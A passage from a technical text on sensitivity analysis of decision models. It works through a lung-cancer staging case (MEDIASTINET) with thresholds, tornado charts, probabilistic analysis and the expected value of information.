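| Biopsy, then chemoradiotherapy if positive and surgery if negative | 1.8205 + 1.3551c |
| Biopsy, then surgery if positive and chemoradiotherapy if negative | 3.1440 − 1.3551c |

At each specificity, the highest line gives the best attainable value. The fourth strategy is best when the specificity is below 0.009, because nearly everyone without spread then tests positive and a negative result is evidence of spread. Surgery for everybody is best between 0.009 and 0.968, and the usual biopsy strategy is best above 0.968. As specificity increases, the best value falls slightly, stays flat and then rises, with a kink at each threshold.

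Such a curve is always convex (it can only bend upwards) because it follows the highest of several straight lines. A strategy that is best at two values of a parameter is therefore best at every value in between, so the admissible interval, the range within which the current strategy stays best, never has gaps.

### When something has already been observed

The lines become curves if the parameter affects the probability of something the decision maker has already observed. Every patient in the lung case has a positive CT scan, and the share of patients with a positive scan depends on how common the spread is. If v is the prevalence before any test, the expected utilities for patients with a positive scan are

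- biopsy strategy: (1.0656 − 0.4042v) / (0.19 + 0.36v)
- surgery for everybody: (1.0685 − 0.4507v) / (0.19 + 0.36v)

Both have the same denominator, the probability of a positive scan. Coupe (2000) proves in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks* that all options in a diagram with one decision share a denominator, because the decision can't change the probability of what has already been seen. The threshold is therefore still the point where the straight lines of the two numerators cross. Here it is a prevalence of 6.2%, far below the published interval of 19% to 42%. At the other end, the biopsy stops being worthwhile only when the prevalence reaches 98%.

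One of Coupe's examples is a 92-year-old patient with cancer of the oesophagus, for whom the best option is no treatment. The diagram gives a 10% chance that a patient who has trouble swallowing food hasn't lost weight. If that number were above 17.7%, the best option would be to insert a tube that keeps the oesophagus open. The recommendation would also change if the utility of an outcome in which nothing gets better or worse fell from 0.6 to below 0.54.

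Observations also affect which numbers matter. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, studied a network with 932 probabilities for finding the stage of oesophageal cancer. Only 206 of them could affect the probabilities of the stages when nothing was known about the patient. When the researchers entered the records of 156 patients, the influential probabilities differed between patients, with as many as 826 for some. A builder should therefore repeat the analysis for several typical cases.

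Their results also show that the steepness of a curve is a poor guide to whether changing the parameter could change the answer. For one patient, the probability of a certain stage rose or fell twice as fast as the parameter, but the parameter had to go from 0.02 to 0.17 before a different stage became the most likely. For another patient, the curves were much flatter, yet moving a parameter from 0.20 to 0.10 was enough. For a third, a change of 0.002 was enough. These examples are about the most likely stage, not the choice of treatment, but the same thing happens with decisions.

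### The thresholds in the lung case

The biopsy strategy gains 0.1018 QALYs for each patient whose spread it finds, and loses 3.0363 for each patient without spread who gets a false positive. If f is the false positive rate, the biopsy breaks even when

0.4319 × 0.1018 = 0.4463 × f × 3.0363 + 0.0001,

where 0.4319 is the share of patients whose spread the biopsy detects, 0.4463 is the share without spread and 0.0001 is the harm from the biopsy. This gives f = 0.032, so the specificity has to be above 0.968. The same calculation gives thresholds for the other numbers.

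| Parameter | Reference value | Published interval | Biopsy is best, ignoring costs | Biopsy is best, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the biopsy | 0.995 | 0.943–1 | above 0.968 | above 0.904 |
| Sensitivity of the biopsy | 0.78 | 0.409–0.985 | above 0.122 | above 0.057 |
| QALYs after chemoradiotherapy, with spread | 1.25 | 0.86–1.64 | above 1.162 | above 0.976 |
| QALYs after surgery, with spread | 1.17 | 0.78–1.56 | below 1.259 | below 1.449 |

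The interval for the biopsy's sensitivity is very wide, but it lies entirely on one side of the threshold, so there is no need for a better estimate. The specificity is known much more precisely, but it could still reverse the decision if costs are ignored. If costs are included, the specificity's threshold falls outside its interval, because the biopsy also saves the price of many operations and so remains worthwhile with more false positives. The two life expectancies could reverse the decision whether or not costs are included.

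The probability of spread above which chemoradiotherapy is better than surgery is also 0.968, but this is a coincidence. This treatment threshold depends only on the sizes of the two losses. The specificity threshold also depends on how many patients the biopsy helps and how many it could harm, which happen to be nearly equal (432 and 446 per 1,000). If the sensitivity were 50%, the specificity threshold would be 0.979, but the treatment threshold would still be 0.968.

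The willingness to pay has little effect on the decision. The biopsy strategy is cheaper than surgery for everybody and gives more QALYs, and chemoradiotherapy for everybody is best only if a QALY is worth less than about €2,400.

Luque and colleagues looked for thresholds in the full MEDIASTINET model by varying each of its 46 independent parameters in steps and checking whether the best strategy stayed the same. The parameters closest to their thresholds were the specificity of the airway ultrasound after a positive CT, its specificity after a negative CT, and the specificity of the biopsy after a negative CT. The ultrasound's specificity is 0.995 and the threshold is 0.99, so the strategy would change if 1% of patients without spread had a false positive instead of 0.5%.

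Ranking parameters by distance alone can be misleading, though. In the simplified case, the specificity is 0.027 from its threshold and the life expectancy after chemoradiotherapy is 0.088 QALYs from its own, but these distances are in different units. Checking whether each threshold falls within the range people find plausible is more useful. The full model's test also counts any change to the strategy, even one that affects few patients or makes little difference to them. If the biopsy's true specificity were 0.96, just below the threshold, the average patient would lose only about four days in full health by having the biopsy.

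### Tornado charts

A tornado chart shows the effects of many parameters in one picture. For each parameter, the analyst calculates the result at the low and high ends of its plausible range, keeping everything else at its reference value, and draws a horizontal bar between the two results. The bars are sorted with the longest at the top, so the chart looks like a funnel. The analyst has to solve the diagram twice per parameter and once for the reference case, or 93 times for the 46 parameters of MEDIASTINET.

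The table gives the numbers for such a chart, using seven parameters of the simplified lung case and ignoring costs. The third column shows the expected utility of the biopsy strategy at the two ends of the range. The last column shows that strategy's advantage over the best strategy without a biopsy.

| Parameter | Range | Expected utility | Advantage of the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of CT | 0.405 to 0.995 | 4.358 to 1.294 | 0.012 to 0.041 |
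| Prevalence of spread | 0.19 to 0.424 | 3.826 to 2.610 | 0.023 to 0.049 |
| QALYs after surgery, no spread | 5.36 to 6.14 | 2.999 to 3.338 | 0.038 to 0.036 |
| QALYs after chemoradiotherapy, with spread | 0.86 to 1.64 | 3.004 to 3.334 | −0.128 to 0.202 |
| QALYs after surgery, with spread | 0.78 to 1.56 | 3.123 to 3.214 | 0.199 to −0.125 |
| Specificity of the biopsy | 0.943 to 1 | 3.098 to 3.176 | −0.033 to 0.044 |
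| Sensitivity of the biopsy | 0.409 to 0.985 | 3.148 to 3.180 | 0.016 to 0.049 |

Only the biopsy's specificity can change the decision, but a chart of expected utility would put the specificity of CT at the top, with a bar 40 times as long. Drawing the bars for the last column instead fixes this, because the parameters that can change the decision are then the ones whose bars cross zero.

The ranges should also reflect how uncertain each number is. Some analysts move every number up and down by 10%, which is simpler but would push the biopsy's specificity above 1 and treat a well-studied number as no more reliable than a guess.

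### Finding admissible intervals in larger diagrams

A tornado chart shows that a parameter can change the decision but not where the threshold is. The crudest way to find the threshold is to solve the diagram at closely spaced values. With steps of 0.001, that takes 1,000 solutions for each probability, or 46,000 for 46 probabilities. Since an admissible interval has no gaps, the software can instead start with one value inside it, where the strategy is best, and one outside, then repeatedly test the midpoint to halve the distance between them. Finding each end of the interval to the same precision takes about ten solutions, so 46 probabilities need about 920 for both ends.

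Using the straight lines is faster still. Two solutions are enough to fix a line, and Coupe needs three for each of the curves that arise after an observation. Nielsen and Jensen published a method in 2003 for finding the range over which the current strategy of an influence diagram stays best. The lines make it possible to check this one choice at a time. For the specificity of the lung biopsy, there are three comparisons:

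- After a positive result, chemoradiotherapy has to be better than surgery, which requires a specificity above 0.9676.
- After a negative result, surgery has to be better than chemoradiotherapy, which requires one above 0.009.
- Doing the biopsy has to be better than skipping it, which again requires one above 0.9676.

The strategy is best where all three conditions hold. The first and third limits differ only in the fifth decimal place, because the biopsy does so little harm that it is worth doing almost as soon as a positive result would change the treatment.

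Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, describe a method that covers all the parameters at once. A decision circuit is the diagram's whole calculation written as a network of additions, multiplications and maximisations. One pass up through the circuit gives the value of the best strategy, and one pass down gives the derivative of that value with respect to every parameter, which is the slope of each line. The software then makes further passes from each maximisation to find where another option would overtake the current one. The circuit may take a while to build, but the builder can reuse it for every later question about the same diagram.

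The method sometimes gives only limits on the interval. In Bhattacharjya and Shachter's example, a woman can buy a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the best strategy is to buy it. According to the algorithm, this strategy is certain to stay best if the probability of sunshine is between 0.44 and 0.67, and certain not to if the probability is below 0.44 or above 0.89. The exact interval is 0.44 to 0.84. The limits are loose because the algorithm also considers situations that the current strategy never reaches, such as having no report, and the best choice in those may change without affecting her. Bhattacharjya and Shachter suggest using the algorithm to pick out the critical parameters, then finding their exact intervals by repeatedly halving the search range.

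### Changing several numbers together

Every method so far keeps all the other parameters at their reference values, but several may be wrong at once. A two-way analysis finds all the combinations of two parameters at which the best option changes. For the specificity c and the life expectancy after chemoradiotherapy x, ignoring costs, the biopsy is worth doing if

c > 1.358 − 0.312x.

On a chart with life expectancy (x) on the horizontal axis and specificity (c) on the vertical axis, the boundary is a straight line from a specificity of 1 at 1.146 QALYs to 0.943 at 1.329 QALYs. The biopsy is best above the line, where the reference values of 1.25 QALYs and 0.995 lie. It is still best if only the specificity falls to 0.98 or only the life expectancy falls to 1.20 QALYs, but not if both do, because a life expectancy of 1.20 QALYs requires a specificity of at least 0.983.

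When costs are included, the condition becomes c > 1.320 − 0.333x. No specificity within the published interval could reverse the decision on its own, and neither could a life expectancy of 1.10. But a specificity of 0.943, which is within the interval, would reverse it if the life expectancy were also 1.10.

The boundary is straight here because the specificity affects only patients without spread and this life expectancy affects only patients with it. When two parameters affect the same patients, expected utility can contain their product, which makes the boundary a curve. The biopsy's sensitivity and the life expectancy after chemoradiotherapy are an example, since a longer life after that treatment raises expected utility more when the biopsy finds more of the patients who need it.

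A three-way analysis adds another parameter. Macartney, Douglas and Spiegelhalter published one in 1984, for a decision about infants with a heart defect. On paper, the analyst usually draws a two-way chart with a separate boundary for each of several values of the third parameter. In the lung case, if y is the life expectancy after surgery for patients with spread, the condition without costs is

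c > 1.000 − 0.312x + 0.306y.

Changing y moves the boundary up or down without tilting it. At the reference value of x, the specificity has to be above 0.946 if y is 1.10, above 0.968 if it is 1.17 and above 0.989 if it is 1.24.

Suppose that the specificity is 0.985 instead of 0.995, x is 1.22 instead of 1.25, and y is 1.20 instead of 1.17. Each of these small errors reduces the biopsy's advantage of 0.037 QALYs by about 0.013. Any two leave the biopsy slightly ahead, but all three together put it slightly behind. Neither a one-way analysis nor a two-way analysis of every pair would show this.

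Checking every combination of parameters quickly becomes impractical. The 46 parameters of MEDIASTINET form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three, and Coupe notes that analyses of three or more parameters are hard to interpret.

In *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams*, Breese and Fertig (2013) try to avoid solving the diagram for every combination of values by giving each uncertain number a range and solving the diagram once. This gives a range of expected utility and a list of the options that the ranges don't rule out. They tested the method on a problem in which an oil company can choose no geological test, a cheap one or a perfect one before deciding whether to drill. They assigned ranges of different widths to the probabilities in three tables and compared the results with those of an exact method, which had to solve the diagram 1,296 times.

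| Width of the ranges | Expected profit, exact | Tests not ruled out, exact | Expected profit, one solution | Tests not ruled out, one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.9 to 42.3 | None | 30.0 to 43.8 | All three options |
| 0.05 | 34.5 to 51.5 | None | 8.0 to 69.4 | All three options |
| 0.10 | 29.0 to 63.0 | None or cheap | −9.2 to 99.8 | All three options |

The fast method gave the same answers as the exact one about when to drill, but it couldn't recommend a test even when the probabilities were almost exact. One reason is that it compares the options' ranges as if the probabilities could differ from one option to another. The lung case has the same problem. As life expectancy after surgery without spread goes from 5.36 to 6.14 QALYs, the biopsy strategy is worth between 2.999 and 3.338, and surgery for everyone is worth between 2.961 and 3.302. These ranges overlap almost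 completely, although the biopsy is better at every value. An interval diagram is therefore useful mainly for ruling options out, because it never rules out one that could be best.

Varying one number at a time can also make a decision look more sensitive to errors than it is. The two life expectancies for patients with spread, 1.25 and 1.17, come from the same publication. If its patients were healthier than a typical hospital's, both numbers are probably too high. Lowering only the first by 0.1 QALYs would reverse the decision, but lowering both by 0.1 reduces the biopsy's advantage only from 0.037 to 0.036. Before relying on a one-way threshold, the builder should ask whether the same source of error would affect other numbers too.

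## Weighing all the uncertainty and deciding whether to learn more

The builder needs the second-order distributions, as well as the threshold, to find out how likely the true value is to lie on the wrong side of the threshold and how much that would matter. For example, life expectancy after chemoradiotherapy in patients with spread is estimated at 1.25 QALYs, and the wrong side is below the threshold, which is 1.162 ignoring costs.

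### Drawing many sets of numbers

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together.

1. Give every uncertain parameter a second-order distribution.
2. Draw one value for each parameter at random.
3. Solve the diagram with those values and record the expected utility of each strategy worth considering.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Count how often the current strategy comes out best.

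Health economists do this routinely. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support*, a study of devices for patients whose hearts fail after a heart attack, used 10,000 draws. *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* used 5,000.

With a single parameter, five draws are enough to show how the method works. Luque and colleagues gave life expectancy after chemoradiotherapy a uniform distribution, which makes every value in a range equally likely. The published interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution, so the whole range is about 0.84 to 1.66 QALYs. The table uses the midpoint of each fifth of that range instead of random draws, and it ignores costs.

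| QALYs after chemoradiotherapy, with spread | Biopsy strategy | Surgery for everybody | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 3.030 | 3.132 | 3.132 |
| 1.09 | 3.099 | 3.132 | 3.132 |
| 1.25 | 3.169 | 3.132 | 3.169 |
| 1.41 | 3.238 | 3.132 | 3.238 |
| 1.58 | 3.308 | 3.132 | 3.308 |
| Average | 3.169 | 3.132 | 3.196 |

The biopsy strategy does worse in two of the five rows. Over the whole range, the chance that it isn't worth doing is (1.162 − 0.84) / (1.66 − 0.84), or 39%. Including costs lowers the threshold from 1.162 to 0.976 and the chance to 17%.

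The biopsy strategy still has a higher average utility than surgery for everybody, despite the 39% chance of being wrong. Its average is 3.169, the same as the diagram gave with the single value 1.25, because expected utility is linear in this parameter. Uncertainty about the parameter doesn't change what the doctor should do today, but it may be a reason to find out more.

### What knowing a number is worth

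Someone who learned the true life expectancy before choosing a strategy would always get the value in the last column, which averages 3.196 QALYs. The gain over the biopsy strategy is 0.027 QALYs per patient, or about ten days in full health. This gain is the value of perfect information about the parameter.

For the general formula, let θ stand for all the parameters, φ for the one of interest and ψ for the rest. E means the average over the second-order distribution, and the maximum is over strategies s.

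Value of knowing everything = E over θ [ max EU(s, θ) ] − max E over θ [ EU(s, θ) ]

Value of knowing φ = E over φ [ max E over ψ given φ [ EU(s, φ, ψ) ] ] − max E over θ [ EU(s, θ) ]

The last term in both is the expected utility of the best strategy on current knowledge. Health economists abbreviate the two values to EVPI and EVPPI (the extra P is for "partial"). EVPI can be calculated directly from the draws of a probabilistic analysis, as the average of the best result in each draw minus the highest average result for any single strategy. EVPPI takes more computation, because for every value of φ the software has to average over the other parameters before choosing a strategy.

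The value of knowing one parameter also equals the chance that the strategy would change multiplied by the average loss from not changing it. Here the loss falls from 0.137 QALYs at the bottom of the range to zero at the threshold, so it averages 0.068 QALYs, and the value is 0.39 × 0.068 = 0.027 QALYs. With costs included, the value is 0.17 × 0.029 = 0.005. The same method gives the values for two other parameters of the simplified case.

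| Parameter | Chance of a change, ignoring costs | Value of knowing it | Chance of a change, with costs | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs after chemoradiotherapy, with spread | 39% | 0.027 | 17% | 0.005 |
| QALYs after surgery, with spread | 39% | 0.026 | 16% | 0.004 |
| Specificity of the biopsy | 5% | 0.003 | 1% | 0.001 |

These values can't simply be added together. Ignoring costs, knowing both life expectancies would be worth 0.041 QALYs, less than the 0.053 sum of their separate values, because learning either one would already prevent some of the same mistakes. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) note in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that learning a group of parameters can also be worth more than the sum of their separate values, which happens when no single parameter can reverse the decision but several together can.

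The calculation of 0.041 also treats the two life expectancies as independent, although they come from the same source. If both were off by the same amount, learning their true values would be worth nothing. Parameters that share a source should therefore be sampled together in step 2, but the strength of their correlation is usually a guess.

Straub and colleagues separate uncertainty that a study could settle from plain luck. Only the first belongs in this calculation. For example, a study could show whether 4% or 6% of patients with spread die after surgery, but not which patients will die.

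### How likely, and with what effect

New information can be likely to change a decision and still bring little benefit. If two drugs never differ by more than a day of life, there may be an even chance that the less favoured one is better, but a trial to find out would waste money. For this reason, Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object to measures that count only the chance of a change. They propose using the value of perfect information instead, which combines that chance with the size of the loss from choosing wrongly, in units such as weeks of life.

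Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, apply this to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, which gave 108 quality-adjusted weeks. The original analysts used thresholds and judged the decision sensitive to five parameters, above all to how much adding radiation to surgery improves disease-free survival. Felli and Hazen gave the parameters distributions based on the ranges in that analysis. Knowing all the parameters would add 6.1 weeks, but knowing any one of the five alone would add less than 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single parameter to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which was not among the five.

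The example is a good argument against relying on thresholds, but it doesn't show how large a gain has to be to matter. Felli and Hazen say that is for the decision maker to settle. A gain of one week per patient may justify a trial for a common disease but not for a rare one.

The other measures are still useful. A threshold needs no second-order distribution, so a doctor who thinks the life expectancy is 1.1 can see at once that the recommendation doesn't hold. A patient may want to know how settled the advice is, and the chance of a change measures that. The value of information is only as reliable as the distributions used to calculate it. In MEDIASTINET, all six life expectancies have an interval of plus or minus 0.39 QALYs, whether the estimate is 0.42 or 5.75. That width is probably a convention rather than a finding from six separate sources, so the 39% and the 0.027 are rough figures.

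Luque and colleagues applied all three measures to the full model, and each gave a different list.

| Measure | Parameters that stood out |
|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | Specificity of the airway ultrasound after a positive CT, its specificity after a negative CT, specificity of the biopsy after a negative CT |
| Chance that the strategy changes | QALYs after chemoradiotherapy with spread, QALYs after surgery with spread, specificity of the ultrasound after a negative CT |
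| Value of perfect information | Specificity of the ultrasound after a negative CT (the only one worth 0.01 or more) |

Although the specificities are close to their thresholds, most are unlikely to be wrong by enough to matter. The two life expectancies are probably on the wrong side of theirs, but the resulting losses are small. Only the ultrasound's specificity after a negative CT appears in every row, probably because about four in five patients with a negative scan have no spread, so a false positive could harm most of those who have the test. With costs included, a false positive rate of 0.8% instead of 0.5% would cancel the ultrasound's benefit compared with going straight to surgery.

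Luque and colleagues conclude that the strategy is robust except to that one number. They don't say whether these tests included costs. The result for chemoradiotherapy fits the simplified case with costs (0.005) better than the one without (0.027), so the conclusion may not hold for a doctor who sets costs aside.

### How precise the numbers need to be

Eliciting numbers is slow, so it helps to know how much precision a diagram needs. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, give a general reason to expect that rough numbers will do. They analysed experiments that pay people for accurate answers and found that someone could miss the best response by a wide margin and lose very little money. They argue that the same is true whenever people choose a point or a cut-off on a continuous scale, because the graph of expected value against the choice is nearly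 flat around its peak.

In the lung case, the probability of spread is 0.995 after a positive biopsy and 0.215 after a negative one, so any treatment threshold between those values leads to the same decision for each patient. Flat maxima are less reassuring when there are only a few options and they differ greatly. For example, withholding surgery from one patient without spread loses 2.85, however small the error that led to it.

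In the best-known experiments on networks, from 1996, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 nodes (*Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, 2013). At the lowest of their three noise levels, a typical error would turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. Across 273 versions of the networks and 291,200 diagnoses of simulated patients, the probability assigned to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly on average. They concluded that getting the right diseases, findings and relationships is much more important than getting precise numbers.

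Part of this robustness comes from the way they measured it. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One system always gives 70%, and another gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Henrion and colleagues show that both get the same average score. But a doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat all these patients with the first system and only half of them with the second. This example shows that an average can hide the harm errors do, although they argue that errors which don't harm the diagnosis won't harm the decision.

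Later tests found more sensitivity. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, report that some of the three networks they studied for finding faults in aircraft were more sensitive than people had believed. Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the 1996 experiment on a 70-variable network for liver disease, using the records of 699 patients. The noise again did little harm to the average probability of the correct diagnosis, and even raised it, but it changed which disease came out as most likely for individual patients.

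They then counted correct diagnoses in eight medical networks. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, but small errors, such as changing 0.8 to 0.72 or 0.86, made little difference. Errors did the least damage when they pushed probabilities towards 0 or 1, and the most when they pulled them towards the middle. In the liver network, noise in the tables for laboratory tests hurt accuracy more than noise in the patient's history. Seven of the eight networks were tested on the same small sets of records they were learned from, and accuracy isn't the same as expected utility, so these results are only a guide.

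A few numbers can still matter a great deal. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, use a network about a fire alarm in which people have reportedly left a building but nobody has seen smoke. The network gives a 50% chance that somebody tampered with the alarm. Raising the general probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% raises that chance to 65%. They prove that changing a parameter can't multiply the odds of an answer, p / (1 − p), by much more than it multiplies the parameter's own odds. Here both odds slightly less than double.

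Precision matters most for probabilities near 0 and 1, where a small change can greatly change the odds. Raising a probability from 50% to 50.5% multiplies its odds by 1.02, while raising a false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% doubles them. This is one reason specificities repeatedly appear among MEDIASTINET's critical parameters. A rough estimate from an expert is enough for most probabilities near the middle of the scale, but a numerical estimate is needed for events that "almost never" happen.

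### When the graph may be wrong

Second-order distributions don't account for a missing arrow or a badly ordered decision. The usual way to check for such errors is to build and solve plausible alternative diagrams, starting with ones that address the limitations the builders already acknowledge. MEDIASTINET's acknowledged limitations include a fixed order of tests and no arrows from the PET scan to the later tests. The model also leaves out PET's ability to find spread to distant organs, which could lead to a different treatment, and it treats the two ultrasound examinations as separate techniques, although some doctors now combine them.

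Trying another order is easy in a small case. Suppose that patients with a positive CT can have both the biopsy and the airway ultrasound, with the second test done only if the first is negative, and that any positive result leads to chemoradiotherapy. With costs included, starting with the biopsy gains 0.130 QALYs per patient over surgery for everybody, and starting with the ultrasound gains 0.123. Both orders find the same cancers, but doing the cheaper test first spares 43% of patients the more expensive one.

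That calculation keeps MEDIASTINET's assumption that the ultrasound finds 92.5% of the cancers the biopsy missed. An arrow from the biopsy result to the ultrasound result would allow a lower figure. There may be no data for the new table, but the builder can calculate that an ultrasound after a negative biopsy is worthwhile only if it finds at least 51% of the cancers the biopsy missed. So the builder only needs to know whether the true figure is above about half, which a pneumologist could probably say.

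MEDIASTINET's structure also assumes an attitude to risk, because it treats every extra QALY as equally good. Bhattacharjya and Shachter give a way to recalculate a strategy's value for different degrees of risk aversion without solving the diagram each time. In the simplified case, this takes a few lines by hand if we ignore costs and treat each life expectancy as the exact length of the patient's life. For a patient with an exponential utility function and a risk tolerance of 2 QALYs, the biopsy is still the best choice, and its specificity needs to be only about 0.86 instead of 0.968, because the patient puts less weight on the later years that a false positive would take away.

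If the alternative structures had led to different recommendations, the builder would have to say which structure is more believable or report both recommendations. Averaging them would hide the disagreement that the decision maker needs to see.

### When to stop

More research is worth paying for only if its expected value is greater than its cost. Otherwise, the decision should rest on current evidence, "despite the uncertainty" (*Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information*).

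1. Calculate the value of knowing everything. If even that is less than the cost of a study, stop.
2. If not, calculate the value of knowing each important parameter, or each group of parameters that one study would measure.
3. For the most valuable group, estimate what a real study of a given size would be worth, and compare that with its cost.

To get the total value, the analyst has to multiply the value per patient by the number of patients who will benefit. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* did this for HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. Of about 24.4 million people with the virus, 37% were on treatment, and 17.4% of those, or about 1.6 million people, were at high risk of not taking their medicine.

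In the lung case, with costs included, knowing life expectancy after chemoradiotherapy is worth 0.0048 QALYs, or €145 per patient at €30,000 per QALY. If 1,000 patients a year face this choice and the answer stays useful for ten years, a perfect study would be worth at most €1.45 million, or a little less if later benefits are discounted.

A real study is worth less than a perfect one, as *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) explains, and sometimes it is worth nothing. For example, a cheap study might show only whether the life expectancy is above or below 1.25. If the answer were "below", the new estimate would be the midpoint of the lower half of the range, about 1.045. That is still above the threshold of 0.976, so doctors would do the biopsy whatever the study found, and the study would have no value. If costs are ignored, the threshold rises to 1.162,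 and the same answer would lead them to skip the biopsy. The study would then be worth 0.025 QALYs per patient, nearly as much as perfect knowledge.

Patients also need treatment while a study is running. A hospital can easily stop doing the biopsy later, so it can start now and collect data at the same time. Waiting for evidence makes more sense for an operation or a new building, which can't be undone.

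The same rule applies to the builder's own time, so another round of expert interviews is worthwhile only if it could improve the choice enough to justify the hours. But the calculated value of information reflects only the uncertainty the builder put into the distributions. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* warns that people tend to make their distributions too narrow, and so underestimate what they could gain by learning more.

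A builder who is about to stop should therefore widen the ranges and run the analysis again. If the range for life expectancy after chemoradiotherapy were 50% wider, the chance that the biopsy isn't worth doing once costs are included would rise from 17% to 28%. The value of knowing that life expectancy exactly would rise from 0.005 to 0.020 QALYs, and the maximum value of a perfect study would rise from €1.45 million to about €6 million. A €3 million study would look wasteful with the original range but might be worthwhile with the wider one, so the ministry should ask where the interval of plus or minus 0.39 came from before turning the study down.
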